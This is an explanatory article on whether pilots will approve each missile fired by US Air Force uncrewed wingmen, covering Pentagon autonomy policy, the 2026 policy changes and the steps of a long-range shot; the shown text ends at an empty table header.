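# Pilot Approval of Each Shot by Uncrewed Wingmen in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat

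## Uncrewed wingmen and long-range air combat

An uncrewed wingman is a jet with no pilot aboard that flies in a team with crewed aircraft. In an ordinary formation, the wingman is a second pilot who supports the leader, covers the sky behind the leader and shoots when the leader's plan calls for it. In an uncrewed wingman, software does most of that job. The United States Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and is buying two designs.

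Some of these jets will carry air-to-air missiles, and Air Force officials have said since 2022 that a person will consent before any of them fires a weapon. The strictest form of that promise is per-shot consent, a rule that a human must approve each weapon release. That person is a pilot in a nearby fighter, who also has to fly their own aircraft and may have to survive a fight of their own.

### Why air forces want them

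Cost is a major reason for the US Air Force's interest in uncrewed wingmen. Its fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because fighters cost so much to develop, buy and run, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Officials estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expected crews to do much of their CCA training in simulation, so the aircraft would fly less and need less maintenance. Over the same years, China built up long-range missiles and air defences that make it harder for a small fleet to control the air.

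The tactical case for uncrewed wingmen is that they let one pilot bring more missiles and sensors to a fight. An F-22, the Air Force's stealthy air-superiority fighter, carries six medium-range missiles in its main weapons bay. If each wingman carried two (an illustrative number), four wingmen would raise the pilot's total to fourteen. Wingmen can also carry sensors to places where flying would be risky for the pilot. One can fly ahead with its radar on while the crewed fighter follows with its own radar off, so if the enemy shoots at the source of the radar signal, the target has no one aboard. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, described the benefits as reach, survivability and mass in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Congressional Research Service also reports a hope that the extra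 aircraft will confuse the enemy.

If pilots must approve every shot, each pilot may have to give more approvals as wingmen add more missiles per pilot. The extra missiles are most useful in the fights where the pilot has the least attention to spare.

### The American programme in December 2026

General Atomics builds the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril builds the FQ-44A Fury. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in the second half of 2025, and reports on test flights still use those names. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, which stopped that type's test flights for about six weeks. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force gave both companies production contracts for the first three lots. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the choice of builders. The price is classified, but Helfrich said it meets or beats the target of a third of an F-35's cost, or roughly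 under $30 million an aircraft.

The planned numbers have grown. In its June announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force described plans for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Three months later, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Meink expected them to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now.

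The software is less settled than the airframes. The Air Force buys the "mission autonomy" software, which flies the aircraft and carries out its tactics, separately from the jet. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply it, and the service plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Any account of how a wingman will request permission to shoot therefore describes software that the Air Force has not yet finally chosen.

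The F-22 will be the first fighter to control the wingmen in the air. The fiscal 2026 budget request included about $12.2 million for 142 control tablets and their cabling. TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft* calculated that this is almost exactly one tablet for each combat-ready F-22. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, with one pilot controlling one wingman. According to the Air Force, as reported in D'Urso (2026), *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

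Nobody outside the Air Force knows how many wingmen a pilot will have in combat. The service's 2023 plan for 1,000 aircraft assumed two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, cites proposals for three to eight per fighter and finds the Air Force's current expectation unclear. If the F-22 were still the only controller in 2032, 500 wingmen divided among 142 tablets would be roughly three and a half per jet. The number would be higher in practice, because maintenance keeps a good part of the F-22 fleet on the ground. The F-35 and the future F-47 are also in line to become controllers, which would lower the figure. Two to four per fighter looks like a sensible range, with eight as the ambitious end.

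### Fighting beyond visual range

In beyond-visual-range (BVR) air combat, crews use sensors to detect and shoot at targets too far away to see. A pilot might spot another fighter from a few miles away on a clear day. Modern missiles can reach several tens of miles or more, though governments classify the exact ranges.

Fighters find and track distant aircraft mainly by radar. A radar in the fighter's nose sends out radio pulses and listens for echoes. The delay of an echo gives the target's distance, the direction of the beam gives its bearing, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed, the rate at which the distance between the two aircraft shrinks. An enemy with a suitable receiver can detect the pulses from farther away than the radar can detect an echo, so fighters also use sensors that only receive. Infrared sensors detect an aircraft's heat, and radio receivers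 detect its radar. From a single aircraft, either kind of sensor measures direction well but distance poorly. Aircraft in a team share what they find over a tactical datalink, a military radio network that carries formatted messages between them.

Computers turn these scattered detections into tracks. A track is a system's running estimate of one aircraft's position, speed and identity, shown as a symbol on the pilot's display. The estimate can be wrong in ways that the symbol does not show. Two jets in tight formation may appear as one track. A single jet may appear as two if two sensors detect it from different angles. When the paths of two aircraft cross, the computer may swap their identities. If detections stop coming, the computer can only project the old course forward, and the error grows with every second. These errors matter for consent because a pilot who approves a BVR shot cannot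 see the aircraft and is approving a shot at a track.

Identifying an aircraft may be harder than detecting it. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which transmits a coded signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence, since the aircraft could be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded. Crews therefore use other evidence too. Spinning engine blades affect the radar echo in ways that can identify the engine, and the target's own radar may match a known type. Crews also consider where the aircraft took off and whether it is following a civil air route. Much of this information comes from outside the cockpit, often from a controller aboard a surveillance aircraft, and the rules of engagement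 set how much of it the pilot needs before shooting.

The standard American weapon for beyond-visual-range combat is the AIM-120, an active-radar missile, meaning it carries its own small radar transmitter. A YFQ-42 has launched one from its internal bay in a test (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

A long-range missile flies in stages because its radar is too small to find a distant target at launch. Before release, the launching aircraft loads the target's position and velocity into the missile. The missile then uses its own motion sensors to steer toward the point where it is predicted to meet the target, while the launching aircraft keeps tracking the target and radios corrections to account for any turns. Near the end, the missile switches on its radar, searches a limited volume of sky, locks on to what it finds and homes in by itself. A fuze sets off the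 warhead when the target is close enough. A fighter that fires an AIM-120 can turn away once the missile's radar has taken over, whereas older missiles such as the AIM-7 Sparrow required the fighter to keep its radar pointed at the target until impact.

The human decision therefore comes early. In the final stage nobody is choosing a target, and the missile will home on an aircraft it finds near the position predicted by the track. If the track was misidentified, or a second aircraft has strayed into the search area, a careful approval a minute earlier does not prevent the mistake.

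The pilot also has to decide quickly. The missile's rocket motor burns for only a few seconds, after which the missile coasts and loses speed. Its reach therefore depends heavily on how high and fast the launching aircraft was flying and on what the target does next. The missile has less distance to cover if the target keeps approaching, but the target may escape if it turns and runs. The launch window is the span of time in which a missile fired at a given target has a useful chance of hitting, and an approval that arrives after it closes is useless. The other side has missiles too, so a late approval can also lead to the loss of the wingman or the pilot.

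### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Discussions of armed drones rely on two similar terms. A human "in the loop" must approve before the drone fires, while a human "on the loop" watches the drone act on its own and can step in to stop it.

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control differ when the pilot does not answer. Suppose a wingman is tracking a hostile fighter and sends the pilot a consent request, a message requesting approval of a shot and listing at least the target, the shooter and the weapon. The pilot is dodging a missile and does not reply for ten seconds. With a human in the loop, the wingman holds its fire and may lose the shot, while with a human on the loop, it shoots when the time for a veto runs out. Jamming that blocks the pilot's reply has the same effect. Per-shot consent is an in-the-loop rule, so adopting it means accepting some lost shots.

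These terms are sometimes used more loosely. "On the loop" can also describe a person supervising an aircraft that flies itself, without specifying what happens when the aircraft is ready to shoot. Pentagon policy instead classifies weapons by whether an operator selected the target.

### The 2022 statements

The Air Force's public promise to keep human oversight of weapons goes back to a Pentagon press roundtable in 2022, before the CCA was a formal programme. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* reports that Major General R. Scott Jobe told journalists there that the Air Force was not after a "Terminator". Jobe was then in charge of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, which runs the service's fighters. He said the drones would take off, land, hold formation and find their routes without help, but there would be "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future" for weapons.

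A moment later Jobe said the human would be "in or on the loop". Strictly, a drone with a human in the loop fires only if the human approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless the human objects. The slip matters little, because Jobe went on to describe an in-the-loop procedure, in which the human would target a particular track, communicate with the drone "and then have it engage". Jobe told reporters to think of the drone as "an extension of your weapons bay".

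Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, said more plainly, "There will be a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane". He imagined an airman looking at possible targets and telling the drone "live, live, die", so that it would spare two and attack the third.

These two descriptions do not quite match. A pilot who fires from their own weapons bay makes a separate decision for each missile, at the moment of firing, using their own displays. "Live, live, die" sorts several targets in a single command. A command with two "dies" would authorise at least two shots, and the drone might then be free to choose when to take each one. Kunkel's sentence about consent is consistent with either arrangement. Per-shot consent is closer to the weapons-bay comparison, but the generals did not explicitly commit the Air Force to it.

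The weapons-bay comparison is also weak because the wingman may be miles from the pilot, tracking a target that the pilot's own radar has never detected. Both the request to fire and the pilot's answer have to travel by radio.

Jobe also hedged on how long the promise would hold. The Air Force did not see a path "right now" to a fully autonomous drone that would be effective in combat and also fit American values and the law of armed conflict. Jobe expected someone flying near the drone to give the approval, through a button or a mark on a screen, "at least early on". Part of that reasoning depends on what the technology could do in 2022, and that part weakens as the software improves. The Congressional Research Service has told Congress that future CCAs may respond to changes in a battle faster and better than human operators can.

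Pressure on the rule will come from the need for speed, because one pilot may not have time to make a real decision on each shot. A pilot with several wingmen would have to read each request, judge whether the computer has identified the track correctly, and answer before the launch window closes, all while flying a fighter that the enemy is trying to shoot down. An Air Force general warned in December 2026 that such pilots could be overwhelmed by data.

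## What an approval covers under United States policy

No published Pentagon rule requires a pilot to approve each shot. Under Directive 3000.09, the main rule for armed drones, an operator must choose what a semi-autonomous drone attacks, but the drone's software may decide when to fire. The Pentagon also permits drones that choose their own targets, usually after a review by senior officials. Per-shot consent is stricter than either arrangement. It is based on Air Force statements, and the service could relax it considerably without breaking the directive. Rules of engagement for a particular war might be stricter than the directive, but commanders usually keep those secret.

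### Choosing a target and choosing a shot

The current published version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers guided missiles and armed aircraft, crewed or not. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The standard cannot require approval of every shot,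 because the Pentagon applies it to weapons that fire without human approval. It also covers commanders, who may exercise their judgment before take-off.

United States policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes systems that an operator can override, so a wingman with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and time the shot. Missiles such as the AIM-120 also fit this definition if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets are in the missile's search area when its radar switches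 on.

The written policy and per-shot consent differ in when the pilot must give approval. Suppose a pilot marks a track as a target. Forty seconds later the wingman reaches a good firing position and launches a missile, which misses, so the wingman launches another. Because the pilot chose the target, the wingman has operated as a semi-autonomous weapon throughout. The definition does not limit the number of missiles or require a second approval. Under per-shot consent, the wingman would have had to request consent before each launch.

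Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not use that phrase, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that work without a human in the loop.

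The directive's rules for controls and displays apply to both categories. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off through clear procedures. The 2023 version added that the interface should show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. For a wingman, that should mean a pilot who presses "approve" knows whether the missile will launch at once or at a time the software selects. The Department of Defense does not prescribe what evidence a consent request must show or how much time the pilot must be given to review it.

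The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous drone with a degraded or broken link would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 text has no such clause, but this matters less than it may seem, because a drone designed to pick new targets when its link fails would not meet the definition of semi-autonomous. Even the 2012 rule let a drone attack a target that the operator had selected before the link failed, which per-shot consent would forbid unless the pilot had already approved that particular missile.

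A more general safeguard still requires weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must break off or get more input from the operator. A wingman that has lost its link can't get more input, so it must break off when it reaches those limits. How much protection this gives depends on how tightly the limits were set beforehand.

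### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a legal review.

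Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. The Air Force describes its collaborative combat aircraft as semi-autonomous, and if that is right, they don't need senior review. A wingman with an autonomous attack mode would need it even if pilots normally used a semi-autonomous mode.

Whether an uncrewed aircraft counts as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon depends on its software and orders as much as on the aircraft itself. Just Security notes that Anduril, which builds the FQ-44A, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. The same drone could fit either category. A software update that let a semi-autonomous wingman choose its own targets would make it an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon would have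 to review it unless an exemption applied.

One exemption that could matter a great deal in air combat waives senior review for operator-supervised autonomous weapons used to defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel" targets, which means equipment rather than people. Scharre counts aircraft among such targets. A separate exemption covers the defence of crewed aircraft, but only local defence against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. Scharre noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles lacks this restriction.

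So a wingman that fires on an enemy fighter coming to attack it might not need senior review or the pilot's approval, as long as a pilot could step in. Pentagon lawyers might read "defending" more narrowly. But when two fighters approach each other with long-range missiles, each threatens the other, and it would be hard to say which shots are defensive.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but Scharre reads the 2023 text as letting any one of them request one. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

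Outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the wingmen have been reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review process for any particular weapon.

### "That flight of four"

Suppose a wingman is tracking each of four enemy fighters approaching in formation, and the pilot tells it to attack "that flight of four". Has the pilot given one approval or four?

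Under the directive, one selection can cover a specific target group, which the Department of Defense defines as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft". Once the pilot has selected a flight of four, the wingman may decide which aircraft to attack first and when to fire at each. The pilot could not select every fighter of a certain model, because a general class or type of target does not qualify. The old directive used the term "specific target group" without defining it. Scharre considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because it is central to what counts as an autonomous weapon.

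Under per-shot consent, the pilot would have to approve at least four releases, or eight if the wingman fired two missiles at each aircraft. The pilot could also stop after the first release.

Suppose the flight splits before the wingman fires, with two fighters still coming and two turning away at a right angle. At an illustrative 600 miles an hour, the pairs would be about 14 miles apart after a minute. Does the selection still apply?

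The directive does not settle this. Just Security raises the same problem with an example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial scouts found twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. According to the article, doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgment.

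For aircraft, the better reading is probably that the selection still holds after the flight splits, as long as the wingman has tracked each of the four without a break. Aircraft in a flight share one leader but often separate in combat, so the Pentagon's example would be of little use if every split cancelled the selection. The operator also selected four particular aircraft, and they are still the same aircraft after they turn.

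This reading depends on unbroken tracks. If the wingman loses the two departing fighters and then picks up two aircraft in roughly the right place, it has to infer that they are the same ones. They could be friendly, or a different enemy flight that the pilot never selected. A fifth aircraft that joins one of the pairs was also never part of the group the pilot selected. A cautious designer would make the selection lapse for any aircraft whose track had broken, and have the wingman ask the pilot again.

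Even with perfect tracks, the pilot's reasons may no longer apply. For example, the pilot may have selected four fighters because they were closing on a tanker, and two have since turned back. The selection may still be formally valid, but the pilot might not make it again. Per-shot consent handles this better because the pilot must approve each target shortly before the wingman fires at it.

### What the pilot can approve

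The example mixes up several things that a pilot could be approving. The table separates them, using orders made up for illustration.

| The pilot approves | Example | What the wingman still decides | Category under the directive | Is it per-shot consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target | "Attack that track" | When to fire, and how many missiles | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the wingman asks again before each release |
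| A single missile | "Fire one missile at that track" | How to carry out the launch | Semi-autonomous | Yes |
| A salvo | "Fire one missile at each of those four" | The order and spacing of the launches | Semi-autonomous | Only in a weak sense |
| A set of conditions | "Attack any hostile fighter that crosses this line in the next five minutes" | Which aircraft to attack, and everything after that | Autonomous | No |

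A salvo could satisfy the letter of per-shot consent, because the pilot has approved every missile before it leaves. But the pilot makes only one decision, so what happens to the first missile cannot influence the approval of the last. Firing one missile at each of four tracks also depends on four identifications, rather than the one needed to fire two missiles at a single track, and the pilot may have checked only the lead aircraft.

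When a pilot gives a conditional order, the wingman is still semi-autonomous if the pilot chooses the target. With "Fire at that track once it is within 30 miles, unless it turns away," the pilot has chosen the target and the software only handles the timing. An order to attack any hostile fighter that crosses a line lets the wingman choose the target, because the pilot may never have seen the aircraft it attacks. A phrase such as "within limits set by the pilot" could describe either order.

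### The Air Force's July 2026 wording

In July 2026, the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 at a simulated target. The announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that are hard to reconcile. It says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying that such tests show the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

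They are easiest to reconcile if the pilot approves a shot and the aircraft then takes it. The aircraft would fly to a firing position, pass the target's position and velocity to the missile, open any weapons bay doors and release the weapon. The "parameters" would be the pilot's choice of target and weapon, perhaps with a time limit. This would be per-shot consent, and it fits the announcement's account of earlier trials, which checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

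Both statements could also be true if the pilot approved only a target and the aircraft chose when to fire. White's sentence fits this arrangement well. The sentence about human control fits only if "the decision to release" means the decision to attack a target rather than to release a particular missile. That reading is strained, though the directive makes much the same distinction. A similar reading would allow a salvo, with the pilot deciding on all the releases together.

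The U.S. Air Force's announcement rules out an order to attack whatever meets a set of conditions, because the aircraft would be choosing the target. White's sentence alone would allow such an order, but the Air Force also declared that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" and called them semi-autonomous.

The announcement therefore rules out a wingman that picks its own targets, but it does not establish that a pilot will approve each missile. White was describing what the aircraft can do, which may differ from what pilots will let it do in combat. The "human operator" who decides may not be a pilot in a nearby fighter. A press release is weak evidence for such fine distinctions, which its writers may not have had in mind. The orders and software settings that would settle the matter are not public.

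### The rewrite of the directive

The directive may soon change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue an updated version and required it to review the directive every year after that.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No new text or announcement had been made public by early December, but the Pentagon could have finished an update without publicising it. The 2023 version is still the latest public one, and nobody outside the government can be sure what any update contains.

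The memorandum gives only general hints. The White House wants the military to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while keeping systems reliable and controllable and respecting the chain of command. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A wingman that a pilot can watch and stop would meet that definition, even if the pilot approves nothing in advance. The memorandum contains no instruction to drop "appropriate levels of human judgment" or to require approval of each shot.

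In a June letter about the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how it would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about possible changes because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Just Security wanted the Pentagon to use the rewrite to explain how tightly bound a specific target group must be, which would help with the flight of four.

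The Air Force's promise of per-shot consent already goes beyond the directive, so a rewrite that loosened the directive would not cancel that promise. It would make the promise easier to abandon, especially if the Pentagon widened the definition of "semi-autonomous" or the exemptions from senior review.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress may write parts of the 2023 directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send its version of the annual defence authorization bill to the full Senate. The bill included a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to codify the directive. If enacted, the provision would effectively override a looser update, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

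The committee's text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Under that requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, step in or end an attack, and fall back on manual control. The bill would also put the senior review process into law and set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

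These requirements would not require the pilot to approve each shot either, because a wingman that fires unless the pilot objects could meet all of them if the pilot had a working link and enough information to intervene. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. NOTUS reported that the text does not specify what human judgment would involve.

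The provision on records may be the most useful one for studying pilot consent. It would require the military to keep the data and the logic behind each weapon's selection of targets. After a mistaken shot at one aircraft in the flight of four, investigators could find out which track the wingman fired at, what its sensors had detected, and why the software still treated that aircraft as part of the group. To judge the approval itself, they would also need to know what the pilot's display showed, when the request appeared, and how quickly the pilot answered. The Arms Control Association's summary does not mention such records. It reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

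In July 2026 these provisions were in a committee draft and were not law. The full Senate had not yet voted on the draft, and negotiations with the House could since have changed or removed any of them.

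## One approved shot, step by step

The pilot approves a long-range shot about halfway through the process. By then, other people and computers have located and identified the target and selected a wingman to fire, and the pilot can check only part of that work. The wingman then has to launch the missile and guide it while the target keeps moving.

The Air Force has not publicly described the full sequence for its wingmen. The table shows one reconstructed from how crewed fighters fire the AIM-120 and from accounts of test shots. A real system might merge some steps or run several at once.

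| Step | What goes in | Who or what acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form the track | Radar, infrared and radio detections | Software on the wingman and other aircraft | An estimate of position and speed |
| 2. Declare identity | The track, transponder replies, engine and radar signatures, outside reports | A pilot or controller, with help from software | A label such as hostile, friendly or unknown |
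| 3. Assign the target | Hostile tracks, and the position and weapons of each wingman | The pilot, or software that proposes a pairing | One wingman paired with one target |
| 4. Compute the firing solution | The motion of both aircraft and the missile's performance | The wingman's software | A predicted meeting point and a launch window |
| 5. Request consent | The target, the solution and the evidence of identity | The wingman's software | A consent request on the pilot's display |
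| 6. Decide | The request and whatever else the pilot knows | The pilot | An approval, a refusal or silence |
| 7. Recheck | The approval and the newest tracks | The wingman's software | Permission to continue, or a cancelled approval |
| 8. Release | The target's latest position and velocity | The wingman | A missile in flight |
| 9. Guide | Newer track data | The wingman or another aircraft, then the missile's own radar | Course corrections |
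| 10. Assess | The target's track after the expected impact | Software and the pilot | A judgment of hit, miss or unknown |

### From detection to request

Suppose an F-22 is flying with its radar off, and a wingman 20 miles ahead has its radar on and detects an aircraft. A single echo gives a position, but the software needs several to estimate a course, and it must determine whether each new echo belongs to an existing track. If the wingman and a surveillance aircraft both track the same fighter but their computers fail to match the tracks, the pilot may get two approval requests for one target.

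The pilot, or a controller who has more information, then has to declare the aircraft hostile. A mistake about identity is especially dangerous because most of the later steps won't reveal it. The firing calculations, for example, only establish whether the missile can hit the aircraft, and the result would be the same for a friendly one.

Next, the pilot or the software pairs the target with a wingman that has a missile left and is in a good position. If two wingmen get the same target, they may waste a missile and leave another enemy free to attack. Under per-shot consent, the assignment only lets the wingman prepare to fire.

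The wingman's software now calculates where the missile and the target would meet, based on a guess about what the target will do. Fire-control software can give one maximum range for a target that holds its course and a much shorter one for a target that turns and runs. A pilot who sees only "in range" in the request cannot tell whether the missile will probably hit or will miss once the target reacts.

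The request can arrive too late, or identify the target by a number that the pilot's display uses for a different track. It can also hide weak evidence, because the screen shows the same word, "hostile", whether the identification rests on an engine signature, a known radar and a take-off from an enemy base, or only on a missing transponder reply.

### The last chance to stop the shot

Under per-shot consent, if the pilot doesn't answer a request, that counts as a refusal and the wingman does not fire. The pilot can still misjudge the target, or answer the wrong request when two arrive together.

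After the pilot approves a shot, the aircraft carries out parts of the sequence by itself, as UK Defence Journal notes. Before release, the wingman should compare the newest tracks with those the pilot saw when approving. If this recheck is too loose, the wingman may fire at something the pilot did not approve, but if it is too strict, small changes will cancel good shots.

The release can also fail if a bay door sticks or the missile's motor does not light. When an Australian MQ-28 fired an AIM-120, the mounting pushed the missile downward, and its motor lit only after the missile had dropped some distance, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

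The pilot's last reliable chance to stop the shot comes slightly before release, because the order to cancel must first reach the wingman by datalink. If jamming cuts the link after approval, the pilot can no longer cancel. The U.S. Air Force says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which would be hard to guarantee under jamming. One safeguard would be to let the wingman fire only if it had received a signal from the pilot within the last second or two, but the enemy could then block approved shots by jamming the link.

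How long the pilot has to reconsider an approval also depends on when the wingman requests it. If the wingman sends the request while still moving into position, it may receive approval many seconds before it fires. In the Australian test, according to Boeing (2025), the MQ-28 adjusted its position and then received authorisation. This order leaves less time for the situation to change between approval and launch, but it also gives the pilot less time to decide before the launch window closes.

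### After release

If course corrections fail to reach the missile, it continues toward the last predicted meeting point and switches on its radar there. A fighter flying at 600 miles an hour, for example, covers 2.5 miles in fifteen seconds, so a missile working from old data may search the wrong part of the sky, where it could find a different aircraft.

It is unclear from public information whether a pilot can abort an AIM-120 in flight. According to published descriptions, the AIM-120D, a recent version, has a two-way datalink, and the Meteor, a similar European missile, can receive a new target from the launching aircraft after release. A missile that accepts new target data could presumably be steered into empty sky, at least until its own radar takes over. But the datalink is weak evidence that an abort command exists, or that it would work from the cockpit of a fighter controlling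 another aircraft's launch. Neither Boeing's account of the Australian shot nor Anduril's account of the first American one mentions an abort command.

A pilot who had fired an older Sparrow could normally ruin the shot by pointing the fighter's radar elsewhere. That would not stop an AIM-120 once the missile's own radar has locked on. Tests can mislead people about whether a missile can be stopped after launch, because test missiles often carry a device that lets safety staff destroy them in flight, and combat missiles may not.

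After the expected time of impact, the wingman's software and the pilot check for signs of a hit, such as the target's track slowing sharply, falling or disappearing. But a fighter that dives close to the ground can also disappear from radar. If the software records that as a kill, the pilot may stop watching an enemy who can still shoot. The software may also record a kill as a miss and request approval to fire at wreckage. A request for a second missile should include what happened to the first.

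### How an approval goes stale

A pilot approves a shot based on what the display shows at that moment, but the wingman fires later. If something important changes in between, the approval goes stale, meaning the wingman still has an approval that the pilot might no longer give. The Air Force's July 2026 announcement of its first wingman shot does not mention a rule for when approvals expire. The rules discussed here are possible designs, and the software the Air Force eventually buys may work differently.

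The simplest case is a target that turns away. Suppose a missile averages 2,000 miles an hour and the target, 30 miles away, flies at 600. The missile travels about 23 miles to reach the target if it keeps approaching, but about 43 miles if it has already turned and is flying directly away, and a real missile would be slowing down all the way. Recomputing the firing solution just before release would show whether the target had left the launch window.

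It would not catch a target that was still within reach but had turned back and was no longer a threat. To cover that case, the wingman could cancel the approval if the target's course had changed by more than a set angle, perhaps 60 degrees. But fighters often turn sharply to make themselves harder to track or hit, and an enemy pilot could escape an approved shot just by turning that far.

Swapped tracks are harder to catch. Suppose the pilot approves a shot at track 27, a hostile fighter, which then crosses paths with a friendly one. The computer gives the number 27 to the friendly aircraft by mistake. A recheck will still pass if it only confirms that track 27 exists, is labelled hostile and is in range.

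The wingman therefore needs to tie the approval to the aircraft as well as to its number. It could store the target's position, speed and sensor signature at the moment of approval and check that the current track follows plausibly from them. It could also cancel the approval whenever another aircraft comes close enough to the target to confuse the radar. A radar beam three degrees wide, for example, is about two miles across at a range of 40 miles, and the radar may struggle to separate two aircraft within it if their distances and speeds are similar. A fresh transponder check before release would also help if the friendly aircraft's transponder was working.

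The third danger is that a friendly aircraft enters the area after the pilot approves the shot. The pilot's identification of the target is still correct, but the missile may lock on to the wrong aircraft when it switches on its radar. A friendly fighter at 600 miles an hour can cover more than three miles in 20 seconds, so an area that was clear when the pilot approved the shot may not stay clear. The wingman should predict where the missile will begin its search and hold fire if any friendly or unidentified aircraft could be there by then. This rule would not protect a friendly aircraft that isn't transmitting and that nobody on the network has detected.

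A time limit is a useful backstop because it works even if the software doesn't recognise what has changed. An approval might lapse after, say, ten seconds, and the wingman would then have to ask again. The clock should start when the sensors collect the data used in the request. If it starts when the pilot presses the button, a pilot who takes eight seconds to answer could give a ten-second approval based on data that is already eight seconds old.

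No time limit can replace the other checks, because two tracks can swap within a second. A very short limit would also send the pilot too many repeat requests. The most sensible design is probably to end the approval at the time limit or at the first important change, whichever comes first. The recheck should only be able to cancel a shot. If the software could replace a lost target with a similar one nearby, the wingman would be choosing its own target.

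### The four public firings

No public test has shown a pilot approving a wingman's shot while also flying a fighter in a contested fight. The four publicly known firings of radar-guided missiles from uncrewed wingmen were all tests against targets that could not shoot back. In the Australian test, the approval came from a surveillance aircraft. The source of the approval in the other tests is not public.

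| Firing | Who held release authority | Where that person was | Who supplied the track | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
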